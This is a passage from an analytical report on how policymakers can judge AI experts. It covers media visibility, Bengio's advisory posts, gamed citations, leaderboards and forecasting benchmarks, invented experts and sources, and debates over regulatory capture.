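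Tetlock's explanation is that journalists like a clear story, and the experts who can supply one tend to see everything through one big idea. In his data, these experts forecast worse than those who combined many ideas and often changed their minds. Audiences may add to the problem, since people tend to trust a confident adviser when they can't check the adviser's record.

Everyone in Tetlock's study was already an expert of some kind, so his result is no reason to prefer an unknown blogger to a well-known scientist. It suggests only that, among qualified people, a novice shouldn't count frequent television appearances in an adviser's favour. It also doesn't show that fame makes people worse at forecasting, because journalists may pick people who were already overconfident.

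Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2019) compared the media visibility and scientific standing of 386 prominent "contrarians", who reject the mainstream view of climate change, and 386 highly cited climate scientists. Across about 100,000 media articles, the contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists, although the scientists had far more authority as measured by publications and citations. In mainstream outlets alone, the two groups were almost equally visible.

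The 49% figure depends heavily on how the researchers selected the two groups. They found many of the contrarians through lists of conference speakers and public campaigners, who are likely to be in the news, but chose the scientists for their citations. The study is therefore better evidence that people can get a lot of coverage without scientific standing than that contrarians in general get more coverage than scientists. Even equal coverage could mislead a novice, because it makes a small minority look like half the field.

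The relationship between fame and accuracy is less clear for AI. Most of the loud predictions that AI Forecast Ledger graded were misses, but company leaders, who are among the most famous people in the field, did well on Todd's scorecard. Their inside knowledge could easily outweigh any tendency for famous people to exaggerate.

### Yoshua Bengio's posts

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, holds more public positions on AI risk than almost anyone. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, and the UN describes him as the most cited computer scientist in the world. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, lists the main posts he has held:

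| Post | What he does or did |
|---|---|
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the British government | Decides the report's final scope and chooses its writers and senior advisers |
| Adviser to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on keeping AI under human control | Helps guide the fund's direction |
| Member of the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act | Advises on general-purpose AI |
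| Co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | Shares the leadership with the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Chair of the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Advises Canada's government on AI safety |

The last term as chair of the report that Kahl could document ended on 31 March 2026. The second edition had come out that February, with guidance from 100 experts from 30 countries, according to a House of Lords debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026).

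Two of the British posts involve money for organisations that Bengio founded. In April 2025 the government announced that it would pay Mila, his research institute in Quebec, £720,000 to hire the writers, designers and other staff for the report. It did not invite other bids. The official notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), says this was because the writers had to answer to Bengio as chair, which no other organisation could arrange, and because Mila had the necessary expertise. The contract ran from June 2025 to March 2026, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender.

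The second payment came from the Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. Bengio is one of the advisers who, according to The Alignment Project, "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. The fund gave one of its 60 first-round grants to LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to be safe by design, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The grant announcement, the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, named Bengio as LawZero's founder.

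Several safeguards are on record. The department said it had assessed possible conflicts of interest for the Mila contract, as the law requires. For the Alignment Project, staff cut more than 800 applications to 101, which expert reviewers and a separate board then assessed in depth. In October 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the advisers have no role in choosing grants. It also said LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months. Kahl points out that the money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally.

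The government has published less about how it applied these safeguards. A member of the Lords asked it to release the conflicts assessment for the Mila contract, or at least a summary. According to Kahl, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that someone carried out the assessment. The October answer also left out which interests the Alignment Project's advisers had declared and whether any had stepped aside from discussions, though the questioner had asked about both. The fund announced its advisers and its first call for applications on the same day, so outsiders don't know whether the advisers had helped set the criteria. Kahl describes these as questions for the institutions, "not allegations against the scientist", and nothing in the public record suggests that Bengio did anything improper.

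The government has been more open about another case. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research, when he accepted a job at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. In a letter answering questions from the chair of a parliamentary committee, McDonald (2026), the science minister, set out the terms that officials had agreed. They barred Clifford from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and from using ARIA's information to help the company. He resigned as chair four days after his new job became public. For his last two months, the department also barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required a report every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. Clifford's case called for stricter terms than a grant to a non-profit would, because he was joining a company with a large commercial interest. But the letter shows that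 a department can publish such terms.

Kahl also asks whether Bengio's later appointments partly reflect his earlier ones. When Britain made him chair of the report, its announcement listed his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. This is only weak evidence that officials relied on the earlier appointment, since they may have chosen him for his research and mentioned the UN to reassure the public. By April 2025, when the government confirmed a further term, he had also delivered an interim report and the first full one, which are direct evidence of how well he does the job.

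The UN had many other applicants to compare him with. Several bodies that judged him separately could easily all have picked someone with his record. But his list of posts would be the same if they had picked him because the others had, or because they all gave the same weight to his Turing Award.

To tell whether each body assessed an adviser independently or relied on her earlier appointments, an outsider would need to know what that body knew when it decided. An official considering an adviser who has held many posts can ask her earlier employers which of her work they examined, whom else they considered, and whether they would have chosen her without her previous posts. Their accounts of how well she did the job are better evidence than the fact that they hired her.

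The nature of the job also matters. Bengio's record as chair is good evidence that he can lead a large group of scientists to a finished report. It is much weaker evidence that he is right about the chance of catastrophe, on which Hinton and LeCun, who shared his prize, disagree with each other. If the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel reach the same conclusion, a policymaker should give their agreement somewhat less weight than if they had no leader in common, because Bengio has helped to lead both.

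## How measures of expertise are gamed

One person can accumulate posts, prizes and press coverage without anyone cheating. But once money and influence depend on them, people have a reason to pursue them directly. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the more familiar wording of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

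A measure of expertise can mislead novices because it is noisy or because people manipulate it. Even when everyone acts in good faith, whoever scores highest on an imperfect measure has probably had luck or publicity as well as ability. Manipulation means deliberately raising a score in ways that don't make anyone a better adviser.

### Why the top scorer disappoints

Suppose an adviser's visibility is her competence plus her promotion. Promotion here means everything else that gets her noticed, such as a good publicist, a famous employer or a lucky early interview. Assume that it is unrelated to competence and that both follow a bell curve. If her visibility is z standard deviations above average, the best estimate of her competence, in standard deviations above average, is

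expected competence = z ÷ √(1 + k)

where k is the variance of promotion (its standard deviation squared) divided by the variance of competence. The table applies this to an adviser whose visibility is three standard deviations above average, which is true of about one person in 740. The last column gives the chance that a less visible adviser, at two standard deviations, is more competent than she is.

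| Variance of promotion compared with competence | Her expected competence | Chance that the less visible adviser is better |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.1 | 24% |
| Four times as large | 1.3 | 36% |
| Nine times as large | 0.9 | 41% |

Even in the last row, her competence is well above average, so a minister who picks her does better than by choosing at random. But the minister would be wrong to think her competence is as exceptional as her fame.

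Manipulation can do more damage, because people who can't win on competence have the most to gain from promotion. If promotion has four times the variance of competence and a correlation of −0.5 with it, the two effects cancel, and visibility carries no information about competence. A novice can't fix this with a standard discount, because a discount worked out before people started gaming the measure would be wrong.

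### Citations for sale

*Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics at ten leading universities about how they judge job candidates. Most of the 574 who replied said they consider citation counts, and over 60% of those took the counts from Google Scholar, a free search engine for research. Fewer than 2% of the people contacted replied, so the exact shares are uncertain.

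The researchers then tried to game Google Scholar. They invented an author at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news, and uploaded them to three websites that host papers before peer review. The papers cited only one another. Google Scholar listed the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, meaning 19 papers with at least 19 citations each. That made the author the 36th most cited researcher on fake news. The citations remained after one of the websites deleted the papers.

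Ibrahim and colleagues also found a company that sells citations, and bought 50 for $300. The citations arrived within 40 days, spread over five papers. Such services now seem routine. According to ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, businesses that used to sell fake papers increasingly offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations. In May 2025, Richardson complained in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that Google had apparently not acted, almost a year after a cat called Larry became the most cited cat on the site.

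Crude fraud is probably rare all the same. Among 1.6 million profiles, Ibrahim and colleagues identified 114 as highly irregular, although they looked only at authors whose citations had suddenly jumped. They examined five of the most suspicious closely and found two warning signs that a librarian could look for:

- Most of the citations disappear in a stricter database. In their best year, the five authors had 96% fewer citations in Scopus, which vets the journals it covers, than in Google Scholar. For comparable authors the drop was 43%.
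- Many papers each cite the author many times. The researchers looked for the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. For the five authors it was between 23 and 45. In a random sample of 900 researchers it was rarely above 10.

Signs that citations have been inflated don't show who is responsible. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake papers that inflated the citation counts of other people's work, including a 2025 conference paper with more than 100 citations. The researchers who benefited most denied any involvement and said they had reported the fakes to publishers.

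### Honest citations that say less

Citation counts can also lose their value as a measure of expertise without any fraud. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) compared rankings by h-index, a measure based on citations, with rankings by scientific awards for the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. The average correlation across the four fields fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. In physics it fell from 0.34 in 2010 to zero.

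Koltun and Hafner link the decline to changes in how scientists share authorship. Some physics papers have thousands of authors, and each author gets full credit for every citation. Among the highly cited physicists, the average number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. The h-index also became less informative among researchers with fewer co-authors, so giant collaborations were only part of the cause. A version of the h-index that divides each paper's citations among its authors remained much more informative, with an average correlation of 0.32 in 2019.

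The timing fits Goodhart's law, since the h-index was introduced in 2005 and soon affected hiring and promotion. But physicists work in large teams because they need large machines, and the study doesn't show that anyone added authors to raise a score. Awards also measure only how peers regard a researcher, and in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, highly cited researchers forecast no better than less-cited colleagues.

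A few social-media accounts promote AI papers, and researchers rely on them to choose what to read because so many papers appear. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers shared by two of these accounts on X. They matched each paper with another from the same year and conference or journal, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors. Papers shared by the first account had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For the second account, the medians were 31 and 12.

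In the 939 pairs with reviewers' scores, the shared papers had scored about the same as the others. This is close to the promotion in the worked example, which adds to visibility but is unrelated to quality. The two curators may still have spotted merits that reviewers missed. Weissburg and colleagues adjusted for hidden differences and still found an effect, though a smaller one, and they note that randomised trials in other fields found no clear benefit from tweeting about papers. They consider the curators useful and urge them to share work by a wider range of people. A policymaker should conclude only that one paper may have twice as many citations as another because of a single post by a stranger.

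### Picking the best score on a leaderboard

Advisers often cite a model's rank on a public leaderboard to show which company or country is ahead. One of the best-known leaderboards is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. To see how much luck was involved, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

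The margins of error for the two scores overlapped, as expected for identical models, but a company that can choose between them will publish the higher one. The margins imply a random error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. With an error that large, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average, without anyone improving the model or making a false statement.

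The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation behind these figures assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. It also argued that a good test should help a company find its best version. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

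Besides picking a lucky score, Meta earned its high ranking with a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the company had used different models for different tests and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

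Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the stricter rules it has since adopted. If a company tested a model in private, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the company doesn't. These rules deal with the substitution and most of the luck. But companies may still test many versions and withdraw the weaker ones, which Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to forbid. An official who hears that a model is "number one" can ask whether the score is preliminary and how many versions the company tried.

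More votes won't correct the score of a model that developers have tuned to please voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data used to train models from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The organisers object that the related test uses an AI judge and fixed questions, so the gain on Arena itself could differ.

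### Forecasting scores and the price of copying

Forecasting tests can be gamed because forecasters can look up what other people expect, even though they can't look up the outcome. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar websites. On its main leaderboard, AI systems can see the market price, which is roughly the crowd's probability for the event.

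Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models copied the market prices they were shown. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. It came first among AI systems on these questions, ahead of newer models. It hadn't broken any rule, but its score was very little evidence of its own judgement.

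The figure became central to a dispute in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that a system from the company Cassi AI had ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the announcement ignored the copying problem and compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a financial reason to object. The 0.994 is also GPT-4.5's figure, so it doesn't show how Cassi's system works. The institute had published the figure itself, and its announcement warned about the age of the human forecasts.

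Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, made the argument more precise by calculating what a pure copier would score. On ForecastBench's scale, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
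| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Copying the market price takes a forecaster about four-fifths of the way from a score of 50 to the top score. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. After allowing for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since good forecasters will often agree with a good market.

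With so many entries, luck also matters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who pointed out that, given enough attempts, some system would beat the human score by chance.

A human adviser could build an impressive record in the same way, by publishing market prices as her own forecasts, but copying would not help a policymaker whose question no market covers. She could also pick easy questions. If she forecasts only events that are 97% likely, and says 97% each time, her average Brier score (lower is better) will be about 0.03. Bastani and colleagues report a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters on ForecastBench. A policymaker should therefore ask how much an adviser improved on the market price or another simple forecast.

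### Invented experts and invented sources

Some of the authority novices rely on is fabricated. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in the British media. Many had AI-generated portraits and comments. One supposed psychiatrist, who worked for a sex-toy retailer, appeared dozens of times. Companies use such experts to get links from newspaper websites, which move the companies' own sites up in search results.

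*Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) examined 250 articles that quoted experts in five British newspapers. In 24 cases the expert did not exist, could not be traced or had no name. The travel company Global Work and Travel admitted that its widely quoted travel writer was not a real person. Waugh and Ponsford chose newspapers that had published fakes before, so the rate elsewhere may be lower. They removed one person from their list after her employer responded, so an expert who is hard to trace may still be real. The named cases mostly involve travel, health, home improvement and relationships, where journalists check experts less than a ministry would. But they show that a press quotation does not prove that anyone has checked an expert's qualifications, or even that the expert exists.

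Governments themselves have published invented sources. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI in March 2026. At least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated, according to SA Accounting Academy's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb reports that the news outlet News24 discovered the problem. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal in late April. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). He admitted that his department had missed them.

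Paying for advice doesn't ensure that it is reliable. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars that Australia's government had paid for a report. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Newsday. Chris Rudge, an academic who studies health and welfare law, spotted the errors after the government published the report. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the government department concerned in a letter that October.

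In both cases, the cause was probably that people used AI to save time and nobody opened the sources. Nothing suggests a plan to deceive. A long list of references is now as weak a sign of expertise as a polished machine-written brief. Checking ten random references in the South African draft would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one fake. Confirming that a source exists takes only a few minutes, so an office can check all 67.

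### What is hard to fake

The table compares the cheapest ways to fake some measures that advisers cite. The price of a fake paper comes from *Fake publications in biomedical science*.

| Measure | Cheapest way to fake it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations in the press | Invent an expert | Almost nothing |
| A long list of references | Have AI write it | Almost nothing |
| Accurate forecasts | Copy market prices | Almost nothing |
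| Citations | Buy them | $300 for 50 |
| A published paper | Buy one | $1,000 to $25,000 |
| A high rank for a model | Test many versions and publish the best | Building and testing the versions |
| Forecasts that beat the market | No reliable method | Skill, inside information or great luck |
| Good answers to sealed test questions | Get the answers in advance | Corrupting or deceiving whoever holds them |

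Good measures of expertise are much easier for competent people to satisfy than for others. An engineer who has spent years testing AI models can answer new questions about them with little effort, while an impostor would have to learn the subject or steal the answers. A high price alone doesn't make a measure trustworthy. A fake paper can cost $25,000, but competent and incompetent buyers pay the same price, so the paper is mainly evidence that the buyer has money.

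The measures that resist faking depend on something the adviser doesn't control, such as future events or answers that someone else keeps secret. If an office reuses test questions, advisers can pass them on to one another, so it needs new ones each time. Advisers are also more likely to try to cheat if the test decides who gets a well-paid post.

Even if nobody cheats, the adviser with the best score has probably had some luck, so an office should judge her on a second set of questions, much as Arena waits for fresh votes. If luck accounts for half the variance in the scores, her second score will on average be half as far above the group's average as her first.

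## Whether AI governance is captured by the most visible advisers

Publicity, prizes and gamed scores matter most if governments act on them. Many critics of AI policy think the wrong people already influence governments, but they disagree about who those people are. Some blame the AI companies, some blame a network of philanthropically funded researchers who worry about catastrophe, and others blame the investors and sceptics who oppose regulation. Critics accuse all three groups of "capture", a word with several meanings.

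### Regulatory capture and capture by visibility

In George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies get a regulator to adopt rules that keep new competitors out. Later definitions are broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, quotes Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which covers almost any successful lobbying.

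*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test for capture. Industry influence on policymakers must lead to a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, such as a weak law, no law at all, or a law that burdens newcomers. This excludes company advice that leads to a good law, as well as bad laws that officials thought up themselves.

Wei and colleagues also describe forms of capture that work through advice. In information capture, companies shape what policymakers know. They may steer attention towards some problems and away from others, withhold facts, or send officials more material than anyone can assess. Cultural capture depends on shared assumptions and social ties. An official may defer to an executive because they share a party or social circle, or because the executive has high status.

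Capture by visibility means that whoever is best known steers policy, where being known does not track being right. It resembles cultural capture through status, but the adviser needs no company and no stake in the outcome. A famous scientist with honest motives could capture policy this way without meaning to. For it to happen, three things must be true:

- governments choose advisers for their prominence;
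- prominence does not track competence on the question at hand;
- policy follows these advisers where better advice would have led somewhere else.

AI governance is captured by the most visible advisers only if three statements are true: officials choose advisers for their visibility, the most visible advisers are not the best ones, and officials follow their advice. If the most visible advisers are also the best, choosing them does no harm, and if officials ignore them, their mistakes do little damage. Someone who gives each statement an independent 70% chance of being true should be only 34% confident that capture is happening.

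### How legislators choose whom to hear

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Seventeen people testified at the first five: eight from technology companies, two academics whom Leach also classed as industry, three other academics, three media representatives and one state official.

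These figures show only where the witnesses worked, but their names give some indication of how famous they were. At the first two hearings, on AI rules in general, the senators heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, from Bengio and Marcus, and from Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist at Berkeley. The only other witness was IBM's head of privacy. At the fifth hearing, on faked videos and recordings in elections, they heard from the heads of three much smaller companies and New Hampshire's secretary of state. The senators seem to have turned to famous people for broad subjects and to specialists for narrow ones.

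Political agreement may matter more than fame in determining which advisers Congress hears. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, compiles records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, and their *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025) examines how partisan incentives shape what Congress hears. A recent AI hearing fits this explanation. In September 2025 a House subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state laws on AI. The Republican majority's three witnesses, from two think tanks and a university, all argued that it should, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

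One of them, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, had also testified in May, according to the institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. The May hearing also included an executive from the US Chamber of Commerce and a Democratic witness who defended state laws. A fellow at the institute wrote that they had testified at three House hearings on AI within three months, on competition with China, state laws and the government's own use of AI. Few people outside Washington would recognise most of these witnesses' names, so they were probably invited more for their views than for their fame.

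Written evidence is just as divided. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Furnas and others that compared the scientific papers cited by committees and think tanks on each political side. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

Influence through less public routes into government also depends on more than fame. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) studied two efforts to bring researchers into policymaking, one of them a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. They conclude that researchers need to build relationships with officials as well as simplify research for them. They add that many academics may not know about existing official routes into government. An organisation that can pay staff to spend time in Washington therefore has an advantage over a university department that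 can't, regardless of which is better known.

Outside funders can also place people inside government. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding or need an outside funder, and companies can help pay for them. A former congressional staffer said that adding technical staff sometimes makes the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. This could be because the staff protect industry or because they know which rules would fail. Foundations that sponsor fellows can gain influence in the same way. To judge how much, an outsider would need to know who paid each fellow, which office they joined and what they worked on.

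There is good evidence that prominence helps people get heard by policymakers, at least on broad questions, but party affiliation, money and personal contacts help too. A better test would measure how often the press had previously quoted each person qualified to testify, then check whether that predicted invitations among people with similar views and experience.

### What prominent advisers know

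Most of the evidence that prominence is a poor guide to competence comes from outside AI, including Tetlock's study of political experts and the experiment with a Nobel laureate's name. But company leaders foresaw the speed of AI progress better than most outsiders did. Prominence is therefore probably a weak guide, though how weak depends on the question.

Status came up as a channel of influence in seven of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with AI policy experts in early 2024. One interviewee said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and out of date, and present "the builders" as the people who truly understand AI. Another said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

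People who build a technology do know things that outsiders don't. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave legislators "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company.

Famous advisers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can check how accurate their estimates are. This limits the influence of fame alone, because an official who wants to follow famous advisers still has to choose among them, and may choose the one whose conclusion is politically convenient.

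### Whether policy follows the companies

Companies have far more lobbyists working on AI than anyone else. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US government on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups hired 5,016 and everyone else hired 1,094.

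The count of lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stricter rules. It includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and many of the lobbyists also worked on other subjects. Even so, 90% of the lobbyists mentioned AI by name. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had 51, more than Amazon. Any influence that lobbyists like these have on policy does not come from being famous.

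Tanglis and O'Grady believe the surge in lobbying has stopped Congress from regulating AI. That may be true, but companies also hire more lobbyists when legislators are considering more bills, and many legislators may have opposed regulation anyway.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees were more cautious. The channels of influence they named most often were setting the agenda, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy, in 13, but most did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The interviews are nearly three years old, and the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. But people outside the industry might see capture more readily, so their doubts are some evidence against it.

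In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to Wei and colleagues. Interviewees said that companies had pushed for the European Union's AI Act to include a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power, so that fewer models would count as advanced. For example, Cédric O, a former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

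*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of capture in 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the Act and about international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It reports 249 cases that fit known patterns of capture. One of the two most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation or is mere red tape. But people can make that argument sincerely, and it is sometimes correct. The study shows what companies and their allies tried, but proving capture would also require showing that their attempts changed the law for the worse.

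Tran and colleagues tested whether companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material in public comments. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies using this tactic would be expected to cite many sources, but universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. The researchers found little sign that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

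Companies may prefer private meetings, and a long list of sources doesn't make a comment influential. Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a public comment, they didn't change the binding text. Agencies often cite and reject comments from well-resourced groups, which helps them defend the rule in court. Even when a rule matches what a company wanted, officials may have reached the same view independently.

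### Whether policy follows the safety network or the sceptics

Critics of the safety network charge that a few wealthy donors have made a small group's ideas look like a scientific consensus. Marshall made a version of this charge in Talking Points Memo, calling the RAND report's reliance on that group a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem". He was giving his opinion of the group's reasoning, and he gave no figures for the group's influence.

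The network does have money and access. Leach points to press coverage of a $665 million cryptocurrency "war chest" at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Donors can gain influence by funding people who already agree with them. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments" that match their own, and foundations can do the same. The researchers remain sincere, but funding makes their views more visible than those of equally able people without a sponsor. Wei, the study's lead author, was a fellow at RAND at the time, so this research on company influence also comes partly from an institution whose sources Marshall distrusts.

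The network's record in Congress is poor. Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the 2023 letter, testified at the Senate subcommittee's second hearing. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, took the danger seriously but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". The network has had more influence in Britain, which commissioned the report that Bengio chaired and set up the Alignment Project. But this would be capture only if the money would have done more good elsewhere, and nobody has shown that.

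Investors and sceptics also spend money to be heard. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many elected officials read this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The sceptics have come closer to getting the federal policy they want, since Congress has passed no broad AI law. Their influence could explain this, but so could frequent deadlock in Congress and a president who dislikes regulation.

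The Senate hearings Leach studied offer some evidence of how advice from companies spreads. Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. Leach argues that senators often left out the uncertainty industry witnesses had expressed. But such hopes for AI were common, so Blumenthal may not have got them from Altman.

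Witnesses may also have less influence than they appear to. The chair of the September 2025 House hearing called it "perhaps the last" before members started work on a bill. If a majority has nearly settled its position and then invites three people who share it, the witnesses support the policy more than they shape it.

### Amodei, Sacks and a company that asks for rules

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that commercial incentives could create a "race to the bottom" and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

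The most famous people in AI do not appear to control American policy. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who had designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach, told the companies to go ahead and slow down themselves. He said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted to rely on product liability instead of a system of official approval. Under product liability, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. This requires no new regulator that someone could capture, but no company could pay for a catastrophe.

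In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the most advanced companies, but warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

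The next month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a fuller set of rules. Companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

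A company that sincerely fears AI has good reason to ask for a law that slows every company, because if it slows down alone, its rivals may overtake it and the danger remains.

A company that cares only about profit may want the same law. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, but accepts that Amodei's concern may still be genuine. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law, so that only their competitors have to spend more. Terry reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of Amodei's proposals. Fixed costs also favour large firms. If testing and paperwork cost every company $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million.

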